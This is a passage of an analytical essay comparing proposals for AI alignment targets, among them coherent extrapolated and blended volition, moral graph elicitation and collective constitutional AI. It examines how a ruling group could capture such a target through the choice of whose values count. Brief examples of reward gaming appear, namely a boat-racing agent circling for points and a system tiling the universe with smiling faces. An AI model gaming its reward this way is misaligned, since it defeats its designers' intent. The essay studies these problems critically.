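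The four measures leave many choices open, including how to weigh them against one another and what kind of average to take. Goertzel mentions the *p*th-power average, in which the designer raises each person's similarity score to the power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*th root. Suppose one candidate set scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for similarity to three people, while another scores 0.6 for all three. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, the first candidate wins by 0.63 to 0.60. With *p* = −1, which penalises low scores heavily, the second wins by 0.60 to about 0.25. The choice of *p* therefore affects whether the target can almost ignore the third person. Goertzel regards such settings as an advantage and expects different groups to argue over them. He suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone specified it as precisely.

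Goertzel also has some experimental evidence against reaching a coherent view by gradual revision. When he used a probabilistic reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the beliefs sometimes ended up very far from where they started, even though there was a consistent set close by. He grants that this process differs from CEV, but the result is still a reason to search directly for a consistent view near people's present ones instead of correcting them step by step.

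An obvious drawback of Goertzel's method is that it includes people's worst wishes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A review of proposals toward safe AI* complains that it includes wishes for the death of other groups unmodified, and that Goertzel uses a desire to murder as his example without dealing with it. The commenter concludes that the method would destroy the world, which seems too strong. Averaging dilutes a hatred that few people share, and the evidence measure can weaken one that rests on a false belief. But neither protects a small group that most people simply dislike. Goertzel admits that his target would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggests sampling people only when they are in a reflective state, which would keep out rage and mania but not settled contempt.

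In 2010 he thought researchers could already test a simple version on artificial agents with explicitly stated goals. Applying it to all of humanity would need a good understanding of the brain and a way to scan it without surgery, which he thought might come within a few decades. One reader asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scans.

In 2012 Goertzel renamed the idea *coherent blended volition* because readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* uses "conceptual blend", a term from creativity research, for combining different values into a harmonious and elegant whole. The new name removes that confusion, but a blend is harder to check than an average because its elegance is partly a matter of taste.

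### Learning from happiness

In his critique of CEV, Hibbard outlines an AI that would recognise when people are happy or unhappy and combine the results for everyone into one number. That number would be its reward in reinforcement learning, so it would learn to behave in ways that raise the number over the long term. Future happiness counts heavily, and unhappiness counts for more than happiness. Suppose a policy made three people happier by one point each and a fourth unhappier by two points. It would score 3 − 2 = +1 with equal weights, but 3 − 4 = −1 if unhappiness counted double, and the AI would then learn to avoid it.

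Hibbard thinks Yudkowsky confuses a theory of intelligence with a theory of what makes an AI safe. Any intelligent system predicts the future to serve its values, so extrapolation needs no special place in the target. Hibbard also rejects calculating humanity's collective wishes in advance and giving them to a superintelligence as its values. In his plan, the AI and humanity continue to interact, so people's later reactions keep correcting it.

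Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of proposal by imagining a system that covers the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replies that such a system would be worse than an ordinary human at telling a person from a doll, which is an odd thing to expect of a superintelligence. He adds that Yudkowsky expects his own system to recognise human screams. Hibbard's reply shows that an advanced AI would be able to tell a doll from a person, but not that it would act on the difference. The boat-racing agent that circled for points was also doing what its reward favoured. Dolls would score nothing if Hibbard's formula measured happiness accurately, so the plan depends on that accuracy.

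Even with accurate measurements, an AI that maximised contentment would have little reason to help people who had adapted to deprivation. Continuing interaction with people helps only if they become unhappy about what the AI is doing.

### Asking people which values are wiser

*Moral Graph Elicitation* shows that an elicited target can capture much more than a questionnaire does. Klingefjord and colleagues developed the method at the Meaning Alignment Institute with support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. It uses interviews about particular situations to map which values people consider wiser than others.

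For their trial they recruited 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when answering.

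The interviews were designed to find the values behind people's slogans. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use to make choices, not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. If a participant offered a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protected, about a time the participant had lived by it, or about someone they admired for doing so. It then wrote a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of what a person with that value pays attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. About 97 percent ended up with one, including people who had begun with a statement such as "Abortion is murder".

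The cards distinguish values that share a name. One person who values honesty may focus on the limits of the evidence, another on how a listener could misunderstand, and a third on whether the words feel true to who they are. The cards can also make opponents seem less opposed. On the abortion question, a chatbot could easily follow both a card about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda and a card about helping her find people in her life with more experience.

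GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one for that context. Becoming wiser here means learning to choose by a new value and no longer needing the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and the finished *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links.

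The researchers used PageRank to choose the winning value in each context. This algorithm scores each item by the links pointing to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring items. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, PageRank puts D at the top, even if nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues liken this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a vote. They reject averaging because it ignores differences in people's circumstances and discards what some of them have learned. Their model is closer to Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared object and eventually approve it.

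### Six criteria and how well the trial met them

Klingefjord and colleagues propose six criteria for a good alignment target, three about guiding a model's behaviour and three about politics.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The target gives specific guidance for specific situations | Every link has a context, and every card lists what to attend to |
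| Generalisable | Values carry over to new situations | Participants endorsed 38.3% of the cards they saw from other questions and 38.2% of those from their own |
| Scalable | The target gets wiser as more people take part | A value common among participants with personal experience of the abortion decision rose to the top |
| Robust | Resourceful outsiders cannot easily steer the target | People who began with ideological statements felt no less well represented |
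| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position was fair |
| Auditable | People can inspect the target and trace behaviour back to it | Each winning value leads back to what individual participants said |

The evidence for legitimacy is the strongest. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent still thought their own value was placed fairly. Each person saw only a small part of the graph, so this doesn't show that they approved of the whole. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent gained respect for the other participants. Nobody asked whether the right people had taken part, or whether the public would approve of a model trained on the result.

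The scalability result is based on one value. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 percent of them, or about 13. It rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This is a promising sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, but one case cannot show that it usually will.

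The near-identical figures for generalisability may mean that the values apply across situations, as Klingefjord and colleagues conclude. But participants may also have approved agreeable cards without thinking much about whether they suited the question. This second explanation is harder to rule out because the researchers picked the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value.

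Robustness is the weakest of the six, and the most important for capture. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a target must withstand tyrants who persuade or threaten and plutocrats who pay for changes. Their experiment only tested whether people who opened with ideological language felt misrepresented by the process. They didn't, but this doesn't show how far an organised group could have moved the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave hackers and malicious actors to later work. They also warn that GPT-4 might have swayed participants, since it wrote the stories that made each change of values sound like progress.

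Some of the agreement comes from the choice of question. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can still agree on how to talk to a frightened girl, without settling the legal dispute. The researchers accept that some conflicts are struggles for power that no balancing value will resolve. They expect these to appear as cycles, in which people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The trial produced one small cycle, and they ignored its links. They suggest handling such cases with separate models for different people or with an ordinary vote. They also don't know whether values would converge similarly in countries such as Nigeria or China.

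The moral graph is an elicited target that is partly idealised, because participants judge which changes of mind count as progress, whereas in CEV an AI would make that judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues object that CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must infer, while anyone can read a values card. They hope that a superintelligence could add values and links for humans to check. The trial gives that hope limited support. Participants accepted many values that others had ranked above theirs, but all those values came from other people.

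### Principles chosen by online vote

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project published by the AI company Anthropic, requires less of its participants. It builds on constitutional AI, in which developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to compare answers. The comparisons become training data. In the collective version, the public supplies the principles. People submit statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and vote on one another's. The statements with the broadest support become the constitution.

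The method looks for *bridging* statements, which appeal to groups of participants who usually vote differently. These may not be the statements with the most votes. Suppose 80 people belong to one cluster and 20 to another. A statement that wins 90 percent of the large cluster and 10 percent of the small one gets 74 votes. A statement that wins 60 percent of each gets only 60, but a bridging method would prefer it because it has broader support across the two clusters. Twitter's Community Notes applied the same principle to notes that users attach to posts.

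Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the statements that survive this process are often too vague to guide a model. Those from the Anthropic project included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Another was that the AI should rectify historical injustices, and a fourth was that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. The list doesn't specify which principle should prevail when two conflict, or what voters had in mind when they approved one. Vagueness may even help a statement win, because people who disagree can each interpret it in their own way.

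For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis consultations with equally representative samples, one repeating Anthropic's study and one on their abortion question. Participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed, higher on every relevant measure of legitimacy. These ratings measure how people felt about taking part, and fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer may feel better than voting on strangers' comments, regardless of how the answers are used. Voting also has the practical advantage of needing no language model, whereas each interview used about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

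### The law as a target

A developer could avoid consulting anyone by making an AI follow the law. Legislators and judges have already collected and combined people's values, the results are public, and courts settle disputes about what the law means. But the law mainly sets limits and seldom tells anyone what to aim for.

Kazeev and Phan give the law roughly this role by including lawfulness in their fixed floor. They argue that predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, as accuracy and competence do, and they compare the floor to John Rawls's *primary goods*, the things a person has reason to want whatever else they want. This explains why people with very different aims might all want stable rules, but not why they should accept the particular rules in force, which can be predictable and still deny half the population a vote.

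If an AI is designed to obey the law, whoever makes the law sets its target. The AI indirectly follows a collective decision when voters can replace the legislature. But if a ruling group writes the statutes and appoints the judges, the AI follows that group without anyone having to tamper with it. The developer must also choose which country's law applies to a system that people use in dozens of countries.

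Another weakness, according to Klingefjord and colleagues, is that AI models are improving much faster than legislatures can write laws for them. They therefore treat law and training on human values as complements. An AI trained only on the law would have little guidance in situations that legislators had not foreseen.

### Flourishing without a single endpoint

The proposals so far produce one target for everyone, or one body of rules for everyone under the same legislature. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose AI that actively helps people to flourish without holding a single picture of a good life. The team includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current alignment work with psychology before it began to study well-being as well as illness. A system that avoids every known harm may still flatter or distract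 its users.

They describe the difference in terms of an *attractor*, a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Safety training pushes a model away from bad attractors but leaves it anywhere in a large region that is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would add several good attractors rather than one, because what makes a life go well differs between cultures and people. International surveys find some common elements, such as the importance of social connections, as well as trade-offs that depend on circumstances.

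The input is therefore each user's or community's own account of flourishing. Developers would apply it when they choose training data, train the system and test it afterwards. This would produce many differently adjusted systems, with many legitimate bodies overseeing them instead of one. Some people might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term plans. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that experts impose on the user's behalf, and warn that a system with hidden moral assumptions could easily slip from one into the other.

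With many targets, a ruling group can't capture them all by capturing one. But every system must still be safe and cooperative, and somebody has to define those terms for all of them. Members of a community can also disagree. If a congregation adjusts its AI to support its way of life, a member who is thinking of leaving may want something very different from what the elders chose.

### From proposals to deployed models

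Moral rightness and CEV could not have shaped a deployed model, because both need a superintelligence to work out the answer. Goertzel's full version needs brain scans of the population. Klingefjord and colleagues had a usable target but left training to later work. To show what a trained model might do, they prompted GPT-4 to pick suitable cards during a conversation and answer accordingly, but prompting does not change the model. The principles from Collective Constitutional AI are easier to use, since developers can put them straight into the existing training process for constitutional AI. GPT-4 came from a much narrower process, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a few company employees usually instruct a small set of paid raters.

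## Capture through the choice of whose values count

Someone has to decide whose values count before anyone can ask or predict what people value. Baum calls this the question of standing. In an idealised target such as CEV, the people included are the *extrapolation base*. A ruling group that controls this choice can get the answer it wants without changing any other part of the procedure.

Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom 60 want freedom of worship and 40 want a state religion. The ruling party has ten members, and nine of them want the state religion. A vote of everyone would favour freedom of worship, but the party can get the opposite result by counting only its members, without falsifying any answers or changing the voting rule. It can defend this choice, perhaps by saying that its members have studied public affairs more closely. A government might likewise count only citizens,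 and a company only the people who helped to build the system.

Yudkowsky wants the base to be everyone now alive. He defends this mainly by asking what rules builders would want their enemies to follow.

### Advice for an enemy

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that AI programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He then imagines Dennis, who considers CEV unfair because he thinks it would be fair for him to own the world outright. Yudkowsky addresses his argument to everyone else rather than to Dennis. He asks them what the programmers should do about people like Dennis, and says he will delete each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Even a selfish adviser then has no way to claim the world and no reason to want Dennis to have it, so the best advice left is to ignore such claims.

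Removing names from the rule for whose values count does not prevent a ruling group from taking control. "Count only people who have passed the party's examination" contains no name, but it would give control of the world to a known set of people. A better test is whether the builders would want their opponents to follow the same rule, which is the subject of a second thought experiment.

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would get the technical part wrong and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-funded university and company researchers, who he thought were more likely to cause a similar disaster first. He also considered a case in which the al-Qaeda programmers are skilled enough to succeed. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women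 to men, but they are cautious, know they are not wise, and dread that future Muslim scholars will look at their AI in horror.

One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence, so that he would not ruin the future of Islam. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there. He would never agree to that, and if he did, he might misread the Qur'an. They need advice that could save him from mistakes he doesn't know he is making. He also needs a reason to accept it, and the best one they can offer is that he would want them to follow the same advice. So they would tell him to extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would refuse to include only Muslims. They should then follow this advice themselves.

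The programmers don't have to give up any of their beliefs to reach this point. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam, as they are sure would happen.

### Builders who would not listen

This reasoning can persuade only builders who fear they are wrong and think a good rule should bind them as well as their enemies. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks readers to set aside projects run by Dennises and projects whose builders aren't cautious enough to suspect they are wrong. He then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know.

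In 2004 he felt fairly comfortable setting the others aside because he expected most reckless builders to fail at the technical work, so their choice of values would make no difference. That assumes the same people do the engineering and choose the values. A ruling group can hire careful engineers and give them a list of values written by someone who has no doubts about them.

Some people also follow the thought experiment but reject its conclusion. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 LessWrong post, accepts that al-Qaeda programmers should use the values of all humanity rather than those of a group of fanatics they picked themselves. But it still relies on the writer's own judgement that some groups are better than humanity as a whole. The al-Qaeda programmers would say the same just as sincerely, so a builder's confidence can't show whether they have chosen well.

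Arbital offers a more practical argument for a full base. Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes, and Bob wants it to follow his. To win the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, Alice must convince them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. If they judge by that standard, they may as well ask for their own wishes to count. Counting everyone is therefore a *Schelling point*, a solution that people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to think of it. If Alice can't win alone, she has reason to accept it even if she doesn't doubt her own morality.

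Someone with an army may not need anybody else's support. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of coherent extrapolated volition, argues that power politics, economics and Darwinian selection run the world, and that the proposal will almost certainly never happen because moral philosophers are unlikely to rally the world behind it. "Almost certainly" seems too strong, since rivals sometimes accept equal terms when none of them can be sure of winning. But the critique is right that agreement depends on a balance of power. A group close to controlling advanced AI by itself would have the least reason to agree to counting everyone's values.

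### Equal weight and its rivals

Even people who need one another's cooperation might not agree on equal votes. A commenter on the Arbital page uses the same names to give five weightings, each of which its supporters could argue for.

| Who proposes it | How much each party counts | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person counts equally | People with little power today |
| Bob | Every creature that anyone can plausibly extrapolate counts equally | Animals and those who care about them |
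| Carol, who is rich | People count according to their current influence | The rich and powerful |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived counts equally | People who hold traditional views |
| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations also count | Large families |

The commenter then argues that if a full base is meant to avoid a fight, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal votes would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which could give them a reason to fight. With about eight billion people alive, an investor whose money the project can't do without would get one eight-billionth of the say. The commenter doubts that the wealth created by advanced AI would make up for this loss of influence, since many people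 also care about how others live.

The comment is a serious objection to the claim that equal votes are the obvious compromise, but weighting people by how much trouble they could cause would protect less well against capture. A dictator with an army would count for far more than his subjects, and the more thoroughly he had disarmed them, the less they would count. The agreed weighting would give him most of what he could get by tampering with the list of people whose values count.

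A short reply to the comment refers the commenter to sections added to the article afterwards, and admits that they probably won't satisfy. Those sections explain why Arbital draws the line around living humans. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- People might be wrong to think that animals should count. If they are right, their extrapolated selves will decide to include animals anyway.
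- The extrapolated wishes of animals might be very strange, and people might regret having given them any power.
- Not everyone cares about animals. Those who do can spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would also justify counting only the people who contributed to the project. The contributors might be wrong to include everyone else, and if they are right, their extrapolated selves could include everyone else for them. The case for counting all living humans, not just contributors, therefore depends on the third reason and the politics behind it. Animals don't fund the project or permit it to go ahead, and they won't be angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. The dead can't object either, and Arbital says the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out.

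A ruling group could exploit that reasoning, because a government that has banned opposition and closed the newspapers faces almost as little protest from its subjects as from the dead. Arbital guards against this by also including people who have no voice, such as very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. Leaving them out seems meaner than leaving out the dead, and they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. The worry about relatives does not protect a population whose relatives are all equally powerless. The simple boundary helps more, because outsiders can detect the omission of a living group much more easily than they can catch a builder misapplying a standard such as "everyone who is well informed".

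### The contributors' veto

A base that includes everyone is also risky, because most people might want something terrible. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its example, the funder and the builder of a CEV system, along with someone who has decided not to oppose them, wonder what would happen if 90 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, wanted to be free to create artificial people and keep them as slaves. The 90 percent would value this so highly that even fierce opposition from the rest could not outweigh it.

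In that case, the usual reasons for sharing power no longer apply. Fairness to the 90 percent would be cruelty to the slaves. The 90 percent had not supported the project or even permitted it, so Fred and Grace would not be betraying them. Nor could the three sponsors regard the result as wiser than their own judgement. But if they simply took control, they would be doing exactly what CEV is supposed to prevent, so Arbital suggests a compromise in three stages:

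1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what their combined CEV would do.
2. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. Their CEV may only accept or reject the plan for everyone, without changing any details. If it accepts, everyone's CEV takes effect.
3. If it rejects the plan, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback as well. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely, and the builders rethink or follow some course they agreed on beforehand.

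The AI also removes certain thoughts from the people it imagines. Nobody's extrapolated self may worry about the coming vote, because people might otherwise tailor their wishes to get past it. The contributors' extrapolated selves may not reject a plan in the hope of getting one they prefer, and must judge only whether it is too horrible to allow. The third-stage filter follows a kind of poetic justice, since someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds for complaint if the builders leave out that part of them with the same disregard.

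The veto is not itself a form of capture. A captured target follows the ruling group's values and ignores everyone else's, but here both the full plan and the fallback come from the values of everyone alive. The contributors can't write a plan of their own. They can only choose between the full plan, the fallback and a shutdown.

Yudkowsky gives the same figure for the influence he would allow programmers if CEV seemed to be going badly. He thinks they should have perhaps three tries. Two of the alternatives he mentions would change whose values count, either to those of an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism or to those of an imaginary civilisation of people from the "99% niceness bracket". He would call it gerrymandering if programmers searched for the version that suited them best, and he tells them to be extremely reluctant to look through as many as sixteen, which would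 carry four bits. But bits measure only the number of options, and a single yes or no may decide whether billions of people's wishes have any effect.

The three-stage plan is also much safer if the contributors are the decent minority, as the example assumes. If the contributors instead wanted slaves and everyone else objected, the contributors could reject everyone's CEV and then reject the fallback, which would leave out their own worst wishes. After the shutdown they would still have the technology and could start again with a smaller base. The ban on strategic thinking is meant to prevent this, but the contributors would have to program it themselves. Someone must also decide who the contributors are. If a government paid for the whole project, it could reasonably claim almost all the weight.

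The veto is therefore best understood as a power to block, which becomes capture if the people who hold it also control what happens after a shutdown. Having someone else control the technology then would be safer, but Arbital leaves the next step to the builders or to whatever they agreed in advance.

### A base of the wise

A ruling group is more likely to claim to be wise than to admit to being selfish. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating the values of a wise group, and nothing in it suggests that its writer wants power. It suggests using Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners, because they are distinguished, politically neutral and an obvious choice to rally around.

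The post gives some practical reasons for extrapolating the values of a few Nobel laureates instead of all humanity. To include everyone, builders might have to scan more than seven billion brains before switching the AI on, and they would have to do something about people who refused. If the system then concluded that humanity wanted nothing coherent and shut down, they would have caused enormous upheaval for no result, and few people would want to try again. A failed attempt with a few laureates would waste only money and the laureates' time. The post also argues that laureates are more likely than the average person to have humane values after extrapolation, and that their finer values might get lost among seven billion others. It regards the loss of everyone else's vote as tiny compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and adds that the laureates' coherent extrapolated volition (CEV)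 might later choose to include everyone.

The post also lists as an advantage that a small, similar group has fewer conflicting wishes, which makes the AI more likely to find an answer. But this makes capture more dangerous, because CEV is supposed to act only where wishes agree, and the disagreements of a large population limit what it can do. With a base of party loyalists, most of those disagreements disappear, and the AI can act on almost anything the party wants. Shrinking the base therefore changes what the target contains and removes one of the main limits on its power. The post notes a related danger, that a small group could come under the influence of a single person or ideology.

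In the discussion below the post, one reader observes that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, and that CEV already asks what everyone would want if they were smarter. Scientific achievement also doesn't prove good character, and another reader worries that laureates have big egos. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2004 that programmers who use their own definition of wisdom to pick the people are "taking over the world by proxy". He added that if the wisest people alive aren't wise enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and it could then do the same for everyone.

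Another reader suggests choosing the base by lottery, which would keep most of the practical benefits. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 10 percent of humanity would usually have between about 80 and 120 places. Anyone who wanted to pack the sample would have to rig the draw, which outsiders could watch. But very small groups would probably have no members in the sample. A people of 10,000 would have roughly one chance in 800 of getting even one.

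Excluding only the worst people leads to the same dispute as choosing the best, though it sounds more modest. One participant wants to keep out psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general". Another replies that one person's jerk may be someone else's best friend, then calls him a jerk to illustrate the problem. The first participant's position is consistent. He would prefer an AI that extrapolated only his values, and would include other people because he needs their cooperation, which is easiest to get from those who want similar things. A ruling party could explain its choice of members in the same way.

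### If only the rulers were extrapolated

A narrow base might do little harm if extrapolation made the people in it kinder. Yudkowsky has some hope of this, and says that things might work out all right even if al-Qaeda programmers chose a group of wise men as the base, as long as the AI extrapolated the men's values instead of following their orders.

Extrapolation would correct some cruelty. A dictator who persecutes a minority because he believes it poisons wells would have no reason to continue if he knew it didn't. But another dictator might know all the facts, enjoy dominating people and have no wish to change. Fred, by contrast, wanted to be rid of his hatred of Steve. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", and this dictator starts from a different place than Fred, so his extrapolation would lead somewhere different. Yudkowsky guesses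 that most people have some wish to be better, though he calls his own evidence for this worthless. Even if he is right, some people who have fought their way to power may be exceptions. CEV also extrapolates people as if they had grown up further together, so if the base contains only rulers, the AI might model them growing up mostly with one another.

Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), gives a more general reason for doubt. Some AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, argue that human values are fragile, meaning that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence pursuing a goal only slightly different from ours could produce a world we would find worthless. Two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary situations might lead to completely different ones in the extreme situations such a system could create. Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply to machines and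 not to other people, and mentions Stalin as a human few would want in charge of the future.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's example of religious and utilitarian moralities, which both tell people to give to charity and not to steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, the religious one might have everyone singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, while the utilitarian one might fill the universe with rats on heroin. Carlsmith adds that many people mostly want good things for themselves, their families and their communities. Two perfectly selfish people could agree on every fact and still want different worlds, because each would want the best for himself.

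Defenders of CEV expect reflection to bring people's values closer together. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He is equally cautious about the hope that rulers' selfish wants would eventually be satisfied, leaving the rest of the universe for more generous purposes. Even then, everyone else would depend on what the rulers chose to do with the surplus.

A ruling group with sincere moral convictions could be as dangerous to the people it ruled as a selfish group, for example if its members were utilitarians. Carl Shulman argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that human moral practice includes habits for living alongside people with other values, and that most forms of utilitarianism ignore these habits. He thinks that following most of these forms with unlimited power would be ruinous for nearly every being now alive.

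The best reply to Carlsmith, from a commenter on the essay, is that the argument seems to prove too much. If sharing the world with powerful people whose values differ from mine were bad for me, population growth would be too, since every new person reduces my share of power. Yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with eight billion. People with different values trade, and each gains from what the others make and discover.

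Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than a machine that wanted only paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that everyone else is a threat. He attributes much of the danger to imagining any one agent as an all-powerful dictator. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they have lived together partly because laws, rivals and other checks kept their neighbours from having unlimited power. Population growth is harmless for the same reason, since the newcomers don't get to rule. This is a good defence of a world in which many people hold power, but it gives no reassurance about an AI that extrapolates only its rulers' values.

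## Capture through claims about what people would want

A ruling group can count everyone's values and still get its way if it controls the account of what those people would want. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, 60 want freedom of worship and the ruling party wants a state religion. The party could count all 60 and claim that they would choose the state religion if they understood society better. Under an elicited target, the 60 could point to the answers they gave, but an idealised target is meant to overrule answers that rest on error, so the party can treat their objections as errors too.

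The dinner host could justify overruling his guest because she would have agreed as soon as he mentioned the almonds. But the 60 citizens have heard the party's case and still disagree, so the party has to appeal to imagined citizens whom nobody can question.

### Forced to be free

The political version of this argument is much older than AI. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asked how people could live under common laws and still obey only themselves. He answered that each person gives up all their rights to the community and in return becomes part of the *Sovereign*, the whole people acting as lawmaker. Each citizen has a *general will*, which aims at the common interest, and may also have a *particular will* that conflicts with it.

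A farmer might vote for a flood wall and later refuse to pay his share. As a citizen he wants the wall, but as a private man he would like his neighbours to pay for it. Rousseau thought the community should make him pay, and that this forces him "to be free" because it protects every citizen from depending on any other individual. Rousseau also held that acting on mere appetite is slavery, whereas obeying a law one has set for oneself is liberty.

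Rousseau's Sovereign includes everyone, so he was not defending rule by a party. He wrote that a man who had enslaved half the world would still have only a private interest, and that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if every generation were free to reject it. The danger arises when a smaller group claims to know the general will better than the people do and forces them to be free on its own authority.

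Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969) describes how a reasonable idea can lead to that claim. He distinguishes *negative* freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from *positive* freedom, being one's own master. Someone who has given in to a bad impulse may come to see themselves as divided between a "real", rational self and a lower one that needs discipline. Other people can then claim to know what the real self wants, and may even identify it with something larger, such as a church, a nation or a class. A party that claimed to speak for the working class could then coerce actual workers in the name of what they truly wanted.

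Quentin Skinner shows in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, that Berlin's account of the "real" self follows the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet almost word for word, so Berlin did not invent this vocabulary to discredit it.

Berlin accepts that it can be right to force people towards a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objects to the further step of treating what someone would choose, if they were different, as what they actually choose, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation". A government that quarantines a traveller against his will has taken away some of his freedom and owes him a justification. If it claims that his real self chose the quarantine, it denies taking any freedom from him, and it can justify almost any later order in the same way.

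Berlin's objection applies to an idealised target such as CEV when someone presents its output as people's own choice. Yudkowsky partly avoids this because he separates a person's decision from their volition and measures the distance between them. A ruling group would have a strong incentive to conceal that distance.

### When Fred protests

In discussing the moral hazard of his idea, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He allowed for "dangerous exceptions", such as between parents and children. A government that calls its people too immature to govern themselves is claiming the exception for parents. Yudkowsky applied the same suspicion to programmers when he warned about taking over the world by proxy.

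Yet Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence go much further than a politician, because an AI need not share people's faults as forecasters and meddlers ("Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies"). He also thinks obedience becomes dangerous when the servant is powerful enough. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to warn him about a dangerous wish, but grants it when Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

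These are good reasons for a powerful AI to do more than follow orders, but they concern how well it predicts and what it does with its predictions. People still define what it has to predict. Suppose the party tells an accurate AI that does not intervene on its own initiative to work out what citizens would want after a thorough political education. If the party also writes the syllabus, the AI will probably report that they would want what the party wants. The party could present that report as a neutral calculation, which would make it more useful than a politician's guess.

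Citizens who disagreed would have little chance of exposing this kind of capture. In Yudkowsky's design, their present decisions count for something, but the horror their future selves are predicted to feel may count for more. He considers it silly, and even harmful, to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. He also guesses that people would be worse off if the AI showed them its reasoning, since they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine. He denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. People could therefore keep their own opinions, but the AI would still act on the extrapolation. It would also be hard to tell an honest system from a captured one if the honest system didn't show its reasoning.

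Yudkowsky expects people to take over eventually, when they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Their direct votes could then decide what happens. A ruling group could make the same promise and never judge its subjects ready. In an honest CEV, the AI would make that judgement instead of an official, by comparing people's votes with their extrapolated wishes. But if the ruling group had written the definition used to extrapolate those wishes, people would count as ready to vote only when they already agreed with the group.

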